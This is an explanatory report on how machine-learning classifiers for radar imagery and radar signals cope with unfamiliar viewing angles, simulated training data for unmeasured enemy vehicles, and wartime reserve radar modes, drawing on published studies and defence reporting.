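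Shaya suggests that filling in gaps may teach a model much about the texture of terrain, but did not test this. The experiment covers only one radar model and one way of adapting it. The ranking on new scenes is also unreliable, because Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt on such scenes.

Another kind of pretraining gave somewhat better results. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), an Air Force Research Laboratory study, took DINOv2, a model trained on web images, and continued its training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images. After fine-tuning on labelled vehicles in the open scenes, the model scored 25% to 27% in the new scenes, compared with 23% to 24% without the radar pretraining. A version whose pretraining also included 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR itself reached 47.6%.

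Those extra images came from all five scenes and included some of the test images, without their labels. Inkawhich acknowledges that this would break the rules of an ordinary test, but argues that a user may sometimes be able to collect images and adapt the model to them before using it. An army could similarly fly over a battlefield and adapt its model to the images before anyone has labelled the vehicles in them. But the extra images showed all 40 vehicle types as well as the new ground, so the experiment does not establish that images of the ground alone would help. It gives even less evidence that the method would help a model recognise a weapon that the enemy keeps hidden. Even with the extra images, the model got more than half of its answers wrong.

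### Changing the viewing angle

To isolate the effect of the depression angle, Shaya kept the training data at 230 images per vehicle type. Shaya trained models on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR, and tested each model at the angles missing from its training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Models trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on new images from that angle.

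Individual results vary widely around the averages. A model trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45, but one trained at 45 scored only 41.6% at 60, although the angle changed by 15 degrees in both cases. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows, which change most between 15 and 30 degrees.

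When the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle was held constant, spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not improve accuracy and could reduce it. With a gap of 15 degrees, models scored 57.9% after training at one angle, 57.5% after two and 56.3% after three. Accuracy at 45 degrees fell from 71.0% when all the training images were taken at 30 degrees to 63.9% when half were taken at 15 degrees instead.

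Images from extra angles are still useful when they fill a gap in the training data. The model trained only at 30 degrees scored 30.0% at 60 degrees. The model trained on images split between 30 and 60 degrees averaged about 76% on new images from those two angles, and lost less than 4 points at 15 degrees and nothing at 45. An army that does not know where its sensors will have to fly has several such gaps to fill.

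These percentages may not apply to military vehicles. Many of the 40 civilian types are similar cars or trucks, which may be harder to tell apart than a tank and an armoured personnel carrier. On an MSTAR test with a 13-degree change of angle, the models that Inkawhich fine-tuned scored between about 85% and 97%. But that test covers few vehicle types, because the public MSTAR images include few at steeper angles. The angles in ATRNet-STAR are 15 degrees apart, so tests on it cannot measure how accuracy changes over smaller gaps.

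### Why a fuller library can make things worse

An army's library of reference radar images will usually cover most vehicles from most angles, but not all. It might have many images of the army's own trucks from every angle but only a few low-angle images of a new enemy launcher. Shaya simulated this by training models on images from two angles and withholding ten of the 40 vehicle types from the second angle. For the other 30 types, the 230 images were split between the two angles. The experiment rotated the withheld types until each had been withheld once.

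One might expect the missing vehicles to do about as well as before, since the model had seen exactly the same images of them. Instead they did worse:

| Training angle of missing vehicles → test angle | Accuracy when every vehicle is missing at the test angle | Accuracy on missing vehicles when the other 30 are present | Missing vehicles given a library name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
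| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

"Library name" here means the name of one of the 30 vehicles that the model had seen at the test angle. In the last row, the model misnamed 91.0% of the images of missing vehicles. It gave a library name to 89.5% of the images, or about 98% of those it misnamed. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other 39 types, only about 77% of them would have been library names.

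The cause probably lies in what the training data imply about frequency. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a vehicle, given an image and the angle, follows this relation:

P(vehicle | image, angle) ∝ P(image | vehicle, angle) × P(vehicle | angle)

The first term on the right describes how well the image fits the vehicle, and the second how common that vehicle is at that angle. In the partial library, every training image at 60 degrees shows one of the 30 library vehicles, so the second term is zero for the other ten. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would never identify any of those ten at 60 degrees, however well the image fitted. When no vehicle has images at 60 degrees, the training data contain no vehicle frequencies for that angle, and the model has to rely on what it learned about the vehicles at 15 degrees.

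The look of a steep image has thus become a shortcut. The model can reduce its training error by treating that look as evidence against the ten missing types, even though it only reflects where the radar was flown. Shaya gives the same explanation, and the results fit it well, but the experiment did not examine the network's internal workings.

An operator would find this hard to notice. In the last row, the model was right about the 30 library vehicles 68.6% of the time at the test angle, so it would seem fairly competent. Its errors would fall mainly on the vehicles the army knew least about.

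### The Air Force missile test

There is much less public evidence from military programmes. One example is a missile-finding program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. After the view changed from an oblique one, the program was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence was about 90%. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Defense One article that reported the remark, adds that the second sensor looked almost straight down and its images showed several missiles instead of one.

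The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to the angle alone. Simpson did not say in the article whether the sensors were radars or cameras. The result comes from an official's remark, without published data, but it is consistent with the SAR experiments.

The missile appears to have been surface-to-surface. The Defense One article describes it that way, as does a passage copied from it in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, which drew on the Defense One article, says surface-to-air, apparently by mistake. The confusion may come from a later paragraph in the Defense One article about how hard it is to get pictures of Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles.

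Simpson's remark relates to a gap in the partial-library experiment, which did not report the model's confidence scores. Shaya describes the wrong names as confident identifications but counted only which names the model gave. That description is plausible, since a closed-set classifier can assign very high confidence to a wrong name. But the experiment does not show whether a confidence threshold would have caught some of the errors.

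### When to pass an image to an analyst

Unlike a new background, a gap in viewing angle is easy to detect, because a radar's operators normally know the angle from which it took an image. Shaya therefore proposes that the software find the nearest angle in the library for each vehicle that might be in the image, and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This needs only the existing model and a record of the angle at which each library image was taken.

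How well the rule works would depend on which vehicles the software checks. If it checked only the vehicle the model named, it would miss most of the errors in the partial-library experiment, because the model usually named a vehicle whose images covered that angle. If it checked every vehicle in the library, one missing entry could send every image from that angle to an analyst. A workable version would probably check only the vehicles that could be in the area, but this would rely on intelligence that may be wrong. Shaya did not test any version of the rule or say how large a gap should trigger it.

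The rule also covers only one kind of gap. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the direction a vehicle faces matters at least as much as the depression angle. The software would have to estimate that direction from the image, and they warn that such estimates can be confused. A vehicle with no entry in the library has no nearest angle to compare, so catching it requires a way to reject unknown classes. Simulated images could fill some of the gaps, but they differ from real ones in ways that also need testing.

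Passing an image to an analyst helps only if the analyst can do better than the model. SAR images are also difficult for people to read, and none of these studies compared analysts with models on the same images. An analyst may have other evidence, such as a photograph, an intercepted signal or an earlier image of the same spot. Without such evidence, it may be safer to report a vehicle of unknown type.

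## Training on simulated images of weapons that cannot be measured

An army may get photographs of a foreign weapon from a parade or a website, but it can seldom fly a radar around the weapon and record it from every side. The main remedy is synthetic data, meaning training examples made by a simulator or generative model instead of recorded by a sensor. In public tests on real radar images, the best classifiers trained only on simulated images have identified 87% to 97% of vehicles correctly. The highest scores come from simulations of the exact vehicles in the test, and nobody could make such a simulation of a hidden weapon.

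### From a 3D model to a trained classifier

Developers start with a 3D model of the vehicle. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) says that if they cannot get plans of a foreign vehicle, they can build the model from drawings, photographs and video. Developers then give each surface a material, which determines how it reflects radar waves. A simulator calculates how the waves bounce off the vehicle and the ground, and software adds the blur and noise of a particular radar. Developers repeat this for every direction, often in half-degree steps.

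If every simulated image had the same grass and the same noise, a classifier could learn these as shortcuts. Developers therefore vary such details at random during training, a method known as domain randomization. Kim and colleagues divide the features of an image into those that real and simulated images share, a, and those peculiar to the simulation, s. With y as the vehicle type, the method aims to average s away:

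P(a, y) = ∫ P(a, s, y) ds

If *s* varies in the same way for every vehicle, it no longer helps to predict *y*, and the classifier has to rely on *a*. This works only if developers think to vary the detail and choose a range that includes its real value.

The French defence software firm Scalian DS tried this in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022). The firm varied the brightness of the background by a factor of about 30, along with the image resolution, the noise and the vehicle's position, and randomly deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points. This variation raised accuracy by 25 points over a fixed background whose brightness was a bad guess, and by 7 points over one whose brightness was a good guess.

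An army simulating radar images of an enemy vehicle it cannot measure is mainly uncertain about the vehicle's shape and materials. It knows its own radar well enough to simulate it accurately, and it can cover unknown backgrounds by varying them widely. Errors in shape are harder to deal with, because even a small one can change a radar image a great deal. Camus and colleagues took their 3D models from the internet and later compared them with photographs of the real vehicles. The model of a truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no rear bumper or front winch. The fuel barrel on a T-62 tank was too high, and a wooden log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle was modelled as metal. On an armoured personnel carrier, a misplaced part at the rear produced reflections that were absent from the real radar images. These were well-known Soviet designs, so errors in a model of a secret vehicle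 would probably be larger, and there might be no photographs to reveal them.

### When the vehicle differs from its model

Much research in this field uses SAMPLE, a data set that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It pairs about 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Its makers had 3D models of the actual vehicles that the radar measured, and used notes and photographs from the measurements to match each vehicle's equipment. In the usual test, a classifier trains on 806 simulated images and then identifies 539 real ones.

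Kim and colleagues found that a common image network scored 52% on this test when trained on unaltered simulated images, and 95% when they randomized the brightness and graininess of the background. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reached 97.4% with a network designed to suppress the background.

However, SAMPLE is an unusually easy test. Its images cover only a 70-degree sector around each vehicle, which leaves out the views from straight ahead, directly behind and exactly side-on. Its makers also shifted each real image until the vehicle lined up with the vehicle in the matching simulated image. In the field, this would require knowing what the vehicle was before classifying it.

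Camus and colleagues undid the alignment and added real images of other T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, whose equipment differed from the 3D models. The best single networks had scored about 90% on the original test, but the best scored 49% on the new one. Randomly shifting the training images raised this to 66%. The fall from 90% to 66% does not measure the effect of different vehicles alone, because the team changed the alignment and the vehicles together. The new test was still mild, since the 3D models still matched the real vehicles for most types.

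The team then ran a harder test with its own simulator, MOCEM, which Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. They trained classifiers on simulated images made from the flawed internet models and tested them on real images from MSTAR, the standard radar data set. The best existing method scored 27%, or 54% with random shifts. The team reached 75% by combining domain randomization with a larger network and adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the way most likely to mislead the network. All the methods had seemed to learn well during training, with no sign of the low scores that followed.

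Real training images do not fully solve this problem either. An older type of network that the team trained on real images of one T-72 recognized 93% of new images of that tank but only 72% of images of other T-72s. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. The classifier trained on simulated images did better on these types, scoring 77% and 80%, but it also used a newer network and averaged the answers of ten models. An army that captures and measures a single enemy tank may therefore still have trouble recognizing others of the same type.

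### Two simulators with the same vehicles

Three years later, the French team measured how much the choice of simulator matters. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used the same internet models and materials in MOCEM and in a newer simulator, Salsa. They trained classifiers the same way on each set of images and tested them on MSTAR.

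Both simulators treat radar waves as rays that travel in straight lines between surfaces and use the same approximation for the last reflection. MOCEM looks for a short list of shapes that dominate radar images, such as flat plates and corners where two or three surfaces meet, and applies a formula to each. Salsa sends out a dense grid of rays, follows each through as many as five bounces, and adds up whatever returns to the radar. It needs no list of shapes, so it can pick up reflections that MOCEM leaves out, but its rays might miss small parts of the vehicle, which MOCEM's search is sure to include.

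| Training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| Both | 87.9% |

Training on Salsa's images led to about 30% fewer errors than training on MOCEM's. The vehicles, materials and training method were the same, so the 5.8-point gap must come from how the simulators calculate reflections. The simulators differ in several ways, including the number of bounces and the treatment of rough surfaces, and the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. It also doesn't measure errors that both simulators make, and they share most of their physics. A developer with no real images could not have known that Salsa was the better choice.

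Using both simulators brought a further gain, which the team attributes to the simulators' different errors partly cancelling out. The combined set also had twice as many images, which may explain some of the gain.

Confusion between two similar tanks, the T-62 and the T-72, caused about a third of the remaining errors. The classifier trained on both sets mislabeled 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62s. If "main battle tank" counts as a correct answer for either, overall accuracy rises to 92.1%. That broader label would be enough for an analyst counting tanks, but not for one looking for the arrival of a new model.

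### The ground under the vehicle

Radar waves also bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so a simulator needs to include a ground surface. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) made a separate training set for each of several surfaces and tested the resulting classifiers on MSTAR. Accuracy was 77.9% when they ignored these bounces and 79.4% with perfectly flat ground. With nine kinds of rough ground, it ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%.

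Moderately rough bare soil worked best, but the team learned this only by testing the classifiers on real images. The MSTAR vehicles apparently all stood in the same field, so one surface might suit them all, but no single surface would suit all the vehicles in a war. Training on all nine surfaces together gave 87%, slightly better than the best single surface, and did not require guessing the right ground in advance.

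This is probably the best evidence that simulation can make up for missing knowledge. The approach depends on speed, because each unknown multiplies the number of images. In 2022, MOCEM needed two weeks on two ordinary computers to produce a full training set. Salsa now produces a set of 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. The team has not yet tried this with turret positions, removable fuel tanks or the vehicle's own materials, which it lists as future work. An army would be least likely to know these details about an enemy vehicle.

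### How to use a few real images

In the 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues suggest that when an army has a handful of real images of a weapon, the images are more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the classifier than for training it. This is plausible because one real image might reveal a misplaced fuel barrel, and fixing it would improve every simulated image of that vehicle, whereas the same image would have little effect among thousands in a training set. But the team did not test the idea by adding a few real images to the training data.

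Studies with ordinary photographs suggest that real images can be very valuable in training. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, compared real photographs of 15 types of military vehicle with simulated images from 3D models and with images from a generative model adapted using the same photographs. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds and names vehicles correctly with few false alarms.

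| Training images | With 8 real photos per type | With 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The detector scored only 26.6 when trained on simulated images alone, far below its score with eight real photographs per type. Adding simulated images to those photographs raised the score by 15 points. The result may not carry over to radar, because the detector had already learned from a vast collection of ordinary photographs and needed only a few more to adapt.

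Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for heat-sensing cameras in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*. Detectors trained only on simulated scenes did poorly on real images, and including even a small number of real images in the training helped a great deal. The simulation did not model the physics of heat and gave each drone a partly random brightness, so a better simulator might have narrowed the gap.

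Testing a classifier on the few real images gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If it gets seven out of eight images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. An image that developers have used to correct the 3D model is also no longer an independent test.

### Generated images

Generative models can make images look more realistic than a simulator does, but they need real examples to learn from. Fokkinga and colleagues adapted their model because general image models do not reliably draw specific military vehicles. The adapted model still tended to show vehicles from the front, whatever viewpoint the instructions specified. The team corrected this by supplying outlines from 3D models. With eight real photographs per type, this raised the score for all three kinds of image together from 79.1 to 82.7. With 24 photographs per type, the gain was less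 than one point.

For radar, *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its generator learns from real radar images. A simulator then uses a 3D model to calculate a map of strong reflections, and the generator turns that map into a realistic image without needing a real one. But the generated vehicle can be only as accurate as the 3D model, and in an earlier French experiment, an older kind of generator could not improve simulated images of vehicles missing from its training data.

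Trying to make simulated images more realistic can even worsen detection. Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, replaced half of a set of real landmine images with computer renderings, and detection scores fell by only about 2%. When they ran the renderings through a generative network meant to make them more realistic before using them, scores fell by 17% to 20%.

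### Checking a classifier without real images

All these scores required real images of the targets. For a weapon that no friendly sensor has measured, developers can test a classifier only on more simulated images, and such tests overstate its accuracy on real ones. In their 2026 study, Camus and colleagues took the classifiers trained on nine surfaces and tested them on new simulated images, distorted to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with about 87% on real images. Jang and colleagues report that a standard network scored 99.9% on simulated SAMPLE images and 93.8% on real ones.

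Faster simulation makes this lack of checks more pressing. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025), who work for an American defence contractor, write in *Simulating the Skies* that opponents can alter a drone within weeks, while official approval of a new threat model often takes months. With Salsa and a few hours of training, an army could have a classifier soon after the first photographs of a new weapon appear, but would still have to decide whether to trust it.

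An army could test this approach on a vehicle it can measure. One team would simulate the vehicle from photographs alone, and another would score the classifier on real images that the first team had never seen. The French team reports that it ran a similar trial, with different targets and a different radar, and got results similar to those on MSTAR. That is reassuring because the team had spent years improving its methods against the same MSTAR images and might have unintentionally fitted them to that test. However, the 2025 paper gives no figures for the blind trial and does not name the targets.

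A successful rehearsal would show that the method can work, but accuracy on the hidden weapon could still be much lower. Even among the ten MSTAR vehicles, the classifier trained with both simulators identified 99% of the bulldozer images but only 76% of the T-72 images.

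## Identifying enemy radars that change their signals in war

Photographs can't reveal a radar mode that the enemy has never used in public. Military aircraft identify radars by comparing their signals with a stored list, so a new signal can leave a crew unable to identify the threat and without a prepared response. In public tests, machine learning has been fairly good at flagging signals as new, but there is much less evidence that it can work out what a new radar threatens or how to counter it.

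### How a warning receiver names a radar

A warning receiver picks up radar pulses and shows the crew which radars are nearby. It records each pulse as a short list of measurements called the pulse descriptor word. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) lists the five standard measurements: time of arrival, radio frequency, width (how long the pulse lasts), direction and strength.

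Subtracting each arrival time from the next gives the interval between pulses, which is a clue to the radar's job. A pulse has to travel to the target and back at the speed of light, c, so a radar with a fixed interval T can measure distance without ambiguity only up to:

R = cT / 2

With 500 microseconds between pulses, a radar can measure range unambiguously up to 75 kilometres. Long-range search radars therefore tend to use longer intervals than radars that guide missiles at short range, though many radars vary their intervals to get around the limit.

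Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so software first sorts them into one stream per radar, a step called de-interleaving. It then compares each stream with a threat library, a list of known enemy signals and the response to each.

| | Frequency | Width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library entry: search radar | 2.9–3.1 GHz | 5–7 µs | 1,900–2,100 µs |
| Library entry: missile-guidance radar | 9.0–9.2 GHz | 0.8–1.2 µs | 240–260 µs |
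| First signal received | 9.1 GHz | 1.0 µs | 250 µs |
| Second signal received | 9.6 GHz | 1.0 µs | 310 µs |

The first signal matches the missile-guidance radar. The second comes from the same radar in a different mode, but its frequency and interval match neither entry. The receiver can report an unknown signal, but the library lists no response to it. The National Interest's *Revealed* (2016) describes this weakness in the F-22 and F-35. Wider ranges in the library might have matched the second signal, but they would also have matched more radars that pose no threat, much as Patriot's broad criteria matched a friendly aircraft.

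A library of this kind can at least return "unknown", an answer an army would lose if it replaced the library with a closed-set classifier. Much research still works on such classifiers. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the task as choosing the most likely signal type from a predefined set.

### Wartime reserve modes

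The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, weapons and other systems that help in battle if opposing commanders do not know or understand them beforehand. An enemy that learned of them in advance could exploit or neutralize them.

A radar's reserve mode may use new frequencies, new intervals between pulses, a new pattern of hopping between frequencies or a new modulation (the way the signal varies within a pulse). Rohde & Schwarz's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022) adds that peacetime collection is unlikely to record such signals, because their owners save them for a serious conflict. The article advertises the company's test equipment, but this point follows from the purpose of a reserve mode.

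Adding a radar mode used to require new hardware more often than it does now, because analogue circuits fixed much of the signal. In a software-defined radar, a program generates the signal, so engineers can add a mode by changing code. *RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) notes that such radars can change their frequency, bandwidth, pulse length, power and modulation from one pulse to the next. According to *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a single software-defined transmitter could even imitate several radars at once.

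An enemy's choice of radar modes is still limited, because an antenna and amplifier work well only over certain frequencies and a signal has to return useful echoes. Engineers can therefore simulate many plausible modes in advance, but they cannot know which ones the enemy has prepared.

### How long an update takes

In February 2016, DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, told a committee of the US House of Representatives how new signals were handled in peacetime. Laboratory analysts worked out how to jam a new signal, and aircraft later received the result in a software update. Prabhakar said this took "months—sometimes years". The National Interest, which reported the testimony, adds that a specialized aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint usually collected the signal.

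The F-35 carries its threat library in a mission data file, along with other information for a particular region. NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024) gives the latest official figure for producing one, about three months. When a Marine squadron deployed to the Middle East earlier than planned, a team finished the squadron's file in six weeks, two weeks after it arrived. That file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, so adding one urgent signal might be much faster. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the United States updated Israel's F-35 files in a week to a week and a half (Losey, 2023, *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say*). Even so, Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the F-35 programme was "still not where it needs to be" on these files.

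The US Air Force wants to be able to update its electronic warfare systems in under three hours. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which makes these updates, used to update F-15s and B-52s every quarter, its commander told Breaking Defense (2023). By June 2024 he was saying that more than half of the wing's 70 systems could meet the goal, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024). He did not say whether the F-35 was one of them. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, declined to give a current figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

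A three-hour update would be a great improvement, but it would come too late to help the first crew that encounters a new radar mode. Aircraft send back their recordings after landing, and engineers in the United States then look for changes. DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024) points out that an enemy could also disrupt the communications that carry the data.

### Detecting an unfamiliar signal

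Software on the aircraft might shorten the delay by flagging new signals during flight. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs score how unusual each input is and flag any whose score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) lists several families of these methods.

The simplest use the classifier's confidence, which can be high for an unknown object. Energy-based methods use the raw scores z instead, and calculate:

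log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A low result suggests an unfamiliar input. In the earlier example, where a familiar tank and an unknown vehicle got the same confidence, this formula gives 4.07 for the tank and −0.93 for the vehicle. A threshold of zero would separate them, though an unfamiliar input with high raw scores would still pass.

Distance-based methods compare an input with the training examples. *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of one at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The network turns each signal into a point in a space of many dimensions and is trained to place signals of the same type close together.

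Each training step uses three signals: an anchor, a positive of the same type and a negative of a different type. The network tries to reduce the triplet loss, which Google researchers had used in 2015 to recognize faces:

L = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin, 0)

Here d is the distance between two points. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the positive is 1.0 from the anchor and the negative is 1.2 away. The loss is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training pulls the positive closer to the anchor or pushes the negative away. Once the distances are 0.6 and 1.5, the sum is −0.4, so the loss is zero and these three signals cause no further change.

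After training, each known type forms a cluster. Casterline and colleagues describe a cluster by its centre, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how far it spreads in each direction. A new signal at point x belongs to the cluster if:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ θ

This measures distance relative to the cluster's spread. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another, and the threshold θ is 9. A signal 4 units from the centre in the narrow direction scores 16, which puts it outside the cluster. A signal 4 units from the centre in the wide direction scores about 1.8, so it falls inside.

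The software labels a signal "unidentified" if it falls outside every known cluster. A second program then searches the unidentified signals for dense groups, each of which may be a new type. This lets the system add a type without retraining the network, which is often impractical on equipment in the field. But a group needs several examples, so one brief encounter might produce only an alarm.

### Signals left out of training

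Casterline and colleagues tested this method on a public set of about 2.5 million simulated communications signals of 24 types. They trained the network on 22 types, leaving out frequency modulation (FM), which is used in broadcast radio, and 16QAM, a digital modulation. The table gives the results when the signal was ten times as powerful as the noise.

| Type left out | Put in a new group | Flagged but not grouped | Mistaken for a known type |
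|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 90% | 9% | about 1% |
| 16QAM | 88% | 6% | about 6% |

The method therefore flagged at least 94% of the signals of each unfamiliar type. It may have missed more 16QAM signals than others because the training data included similar types, such as 32QAM. A reserve mode could also resemble a mode already in the library.

The method also failed to identify about 2% of familiar signals, so where new signals are rare, most of its alarms could be false, as with the missile-launcher detector described earlier. Grouping the unidentified signals should help, because signals from one new radar should be close together and false alarms should be scattered. In the experiment, however, some familiar signals formed a false new group.

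The features the network learns may be a more serious limit. Training rewards the network for separating the known types, so it may discard details that do not help with this. A new signal that differs only in such details would fall within a known cluster, and no threshold would reveal it.

The choice of unknown signals also greatly affects the score. Fredieu, Martone and Buehrer (2021), in *Open-set Classification of Common Waveforms Using A Deep Feed-forward Network*, reported 98% accuracy with unknown signals included, but those signals were simulated Bluetooth and white noise, which are nothing like a disguised radar. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports 96% in a test on drone radio signals that included unknown types. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors* notes that earlier results on identifying individual transmitters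 depended heavily on which ones the researchers treated as known and which as unknown. It also describes the difficulty of setting a detector's threshold without examples of unknown signals, which an army does not have before a war.

Most of these tests also start with an already isolated signal. Agnihotri and Kaur tested a learned method for sorting mixed pulses by transmitter, using simulated recordings with up to 110 transmitters. It scored 0.58 on the F1 scale, where 1 means every pulse is in the right group. In a simpler simulation of their own, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.75 as the share of lost pulses rose from 10% to 30%. The test pulses came from later parts of the same recordings as the training pulses, so training probably included many of the same transmitters.

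### When the signal environment changes

War can make even known radars harder to recognize. A receiver may miss pulses because of jamming or heavy signal traffic, and it may record false ones. If a radar sends a pulse every 500 microseconds and the receiver misses one, the measured interval becomes 1,000 microseconds. If the receiver misses half of the pulses at random, half of the intervals it measures are wrong, even without false pulses.

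In *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained several networks to recognize ten simulated radars under one set of conditions. They then measured the effect of changing the rates of lost pulses, false pulses and measurement error.

| Test conditions | Pulses lost | False pulses per 100 real ones | Ordinary network | Wu and colleagues' method |
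|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner than training | 5% | 20 | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| Same as training | 20% | 40 | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Worse | 30% | 60 | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| Worst | 50% | 80 | 48.2% | 72.6% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell by almost half in the worst conditions. It also did worse on cleaner signals than on signals like those in training, so it had apparently adapted to a particular level of noise.

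Wu and colleagues randomly added, removed and shifted pulses during training to make their own network less dependent on the noise level. They also trained part of the network to detect which noise conditions a signal came from, and trained the rest to prevent that detection. The method recovered about half of the lost accuracy in the worst conditions. But the test used the same three types of signal changes as the training, in different amounts, and included no new radars.

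The method also relies on the assumption that each radar keeps its usual pattern of intervals. Wu and colleagues avoided altering that pattern in training because a different pattern would represent a different radar. A reserve mode that changed the intervals would therefore break that assumption.

Another approach is to identify a radar by features that new software leaves unchanged. Small manufacturing differences distort each transmitter's signal, and these distortions might identify a known radar even in a new mode. In *BladeSEI*, White and colleagues recorded 12 radio transmitters of the same model and trained networks to tell them apart. With a very strong signal, the best network scored above 0.98 out of 1. When the signal was only ten times as powerful as the noise, its scores fell to 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for one that swept across frequencies.

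Those scores come from one receiver channel and one recording session. White and colleagues warn that a network may take another shortcut by learning quirks of the receiver or the session instead of the transmitter. They recorded the transmitters again on a second day, and once more after heating them, but left tests across these recordings to later work. They also trained and tested on each type of pulse separately, so the experiment does not show that a network can recognize a transmitter after its signal changes. Even if a network can do this, an army would first need a recording of that individual radar.

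### From an alarm to a response

DARPA set its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme four tasks, all to be done in real time during the mission: isolate an unknown radar signal from the others, deduce what threat the radar poses, generate a signal to counter it, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure worked.

Unfamiliar-input detection helps mainly with the first task. A signal missing from the library might come from a missile battery, a new civilian radar or an ally's ship. Its interval and frequency give some clues to its purpose, and its direction may help if the crew knows what is on the ground there. Casterline and colleagues acknowledge that their method recognizes only the modulation, and that confident identification would require other information, such as direction and location.

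Choosing a response is harder still, because it depends partly on how the enemy radar processes echoes, which an aircraft cannot observe in the pulses it records. Two radars could send identical pulses and react differently to the same jamming. An adaptive system can try a response and watch what happens, but the result may be ambiguous. A radar that stops transmitting may have lost its target, or its crew may have switched it off to hide. Rohde & Schwarz also warn that a radar might detect an adaptive opponent and keep changing its signals.

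There is little public evidence on the DARPA programme's results. According to Breaking Defense, the contractor, BAE Systems, said that its system had characterized and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment and would next be tried on the most advanced radars in the US inventory. The statement gave no success rate. Testing on American radars is a reasonable step because engineers can check the answers, but an enemy's radar may behave differently. Casterline and colleagues say that the programme succeeded in applying machine learning to threat radar signals, but they also give no figures. The results kept secret may well include better ones, as well as failures.

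Public research has the same gap. Agnihotri and Kaur used simulated data because governments classify real recordings of enemy radars. The *RadarML* data set contains about two million real transmissions, but White and colleagues produced them with their own equipment in a shielded chamber. Researchers can use such data to test whether a method copes with real hardware, but not how well it handles a mode that an enemy designed to be unexpected.

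Newer systems may at least shorten the time between identifying a signal and using that knowledge. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that an AI model had identified emitters during an F-35 test flight in Nevada. Engineers then labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company gave no accuracy figures and did not say whose emitters they were. Quick retraining is useful only if the label is right, and to label a reserve mode, somebody still has to work out which radar sent the signal and what that radar was doing.

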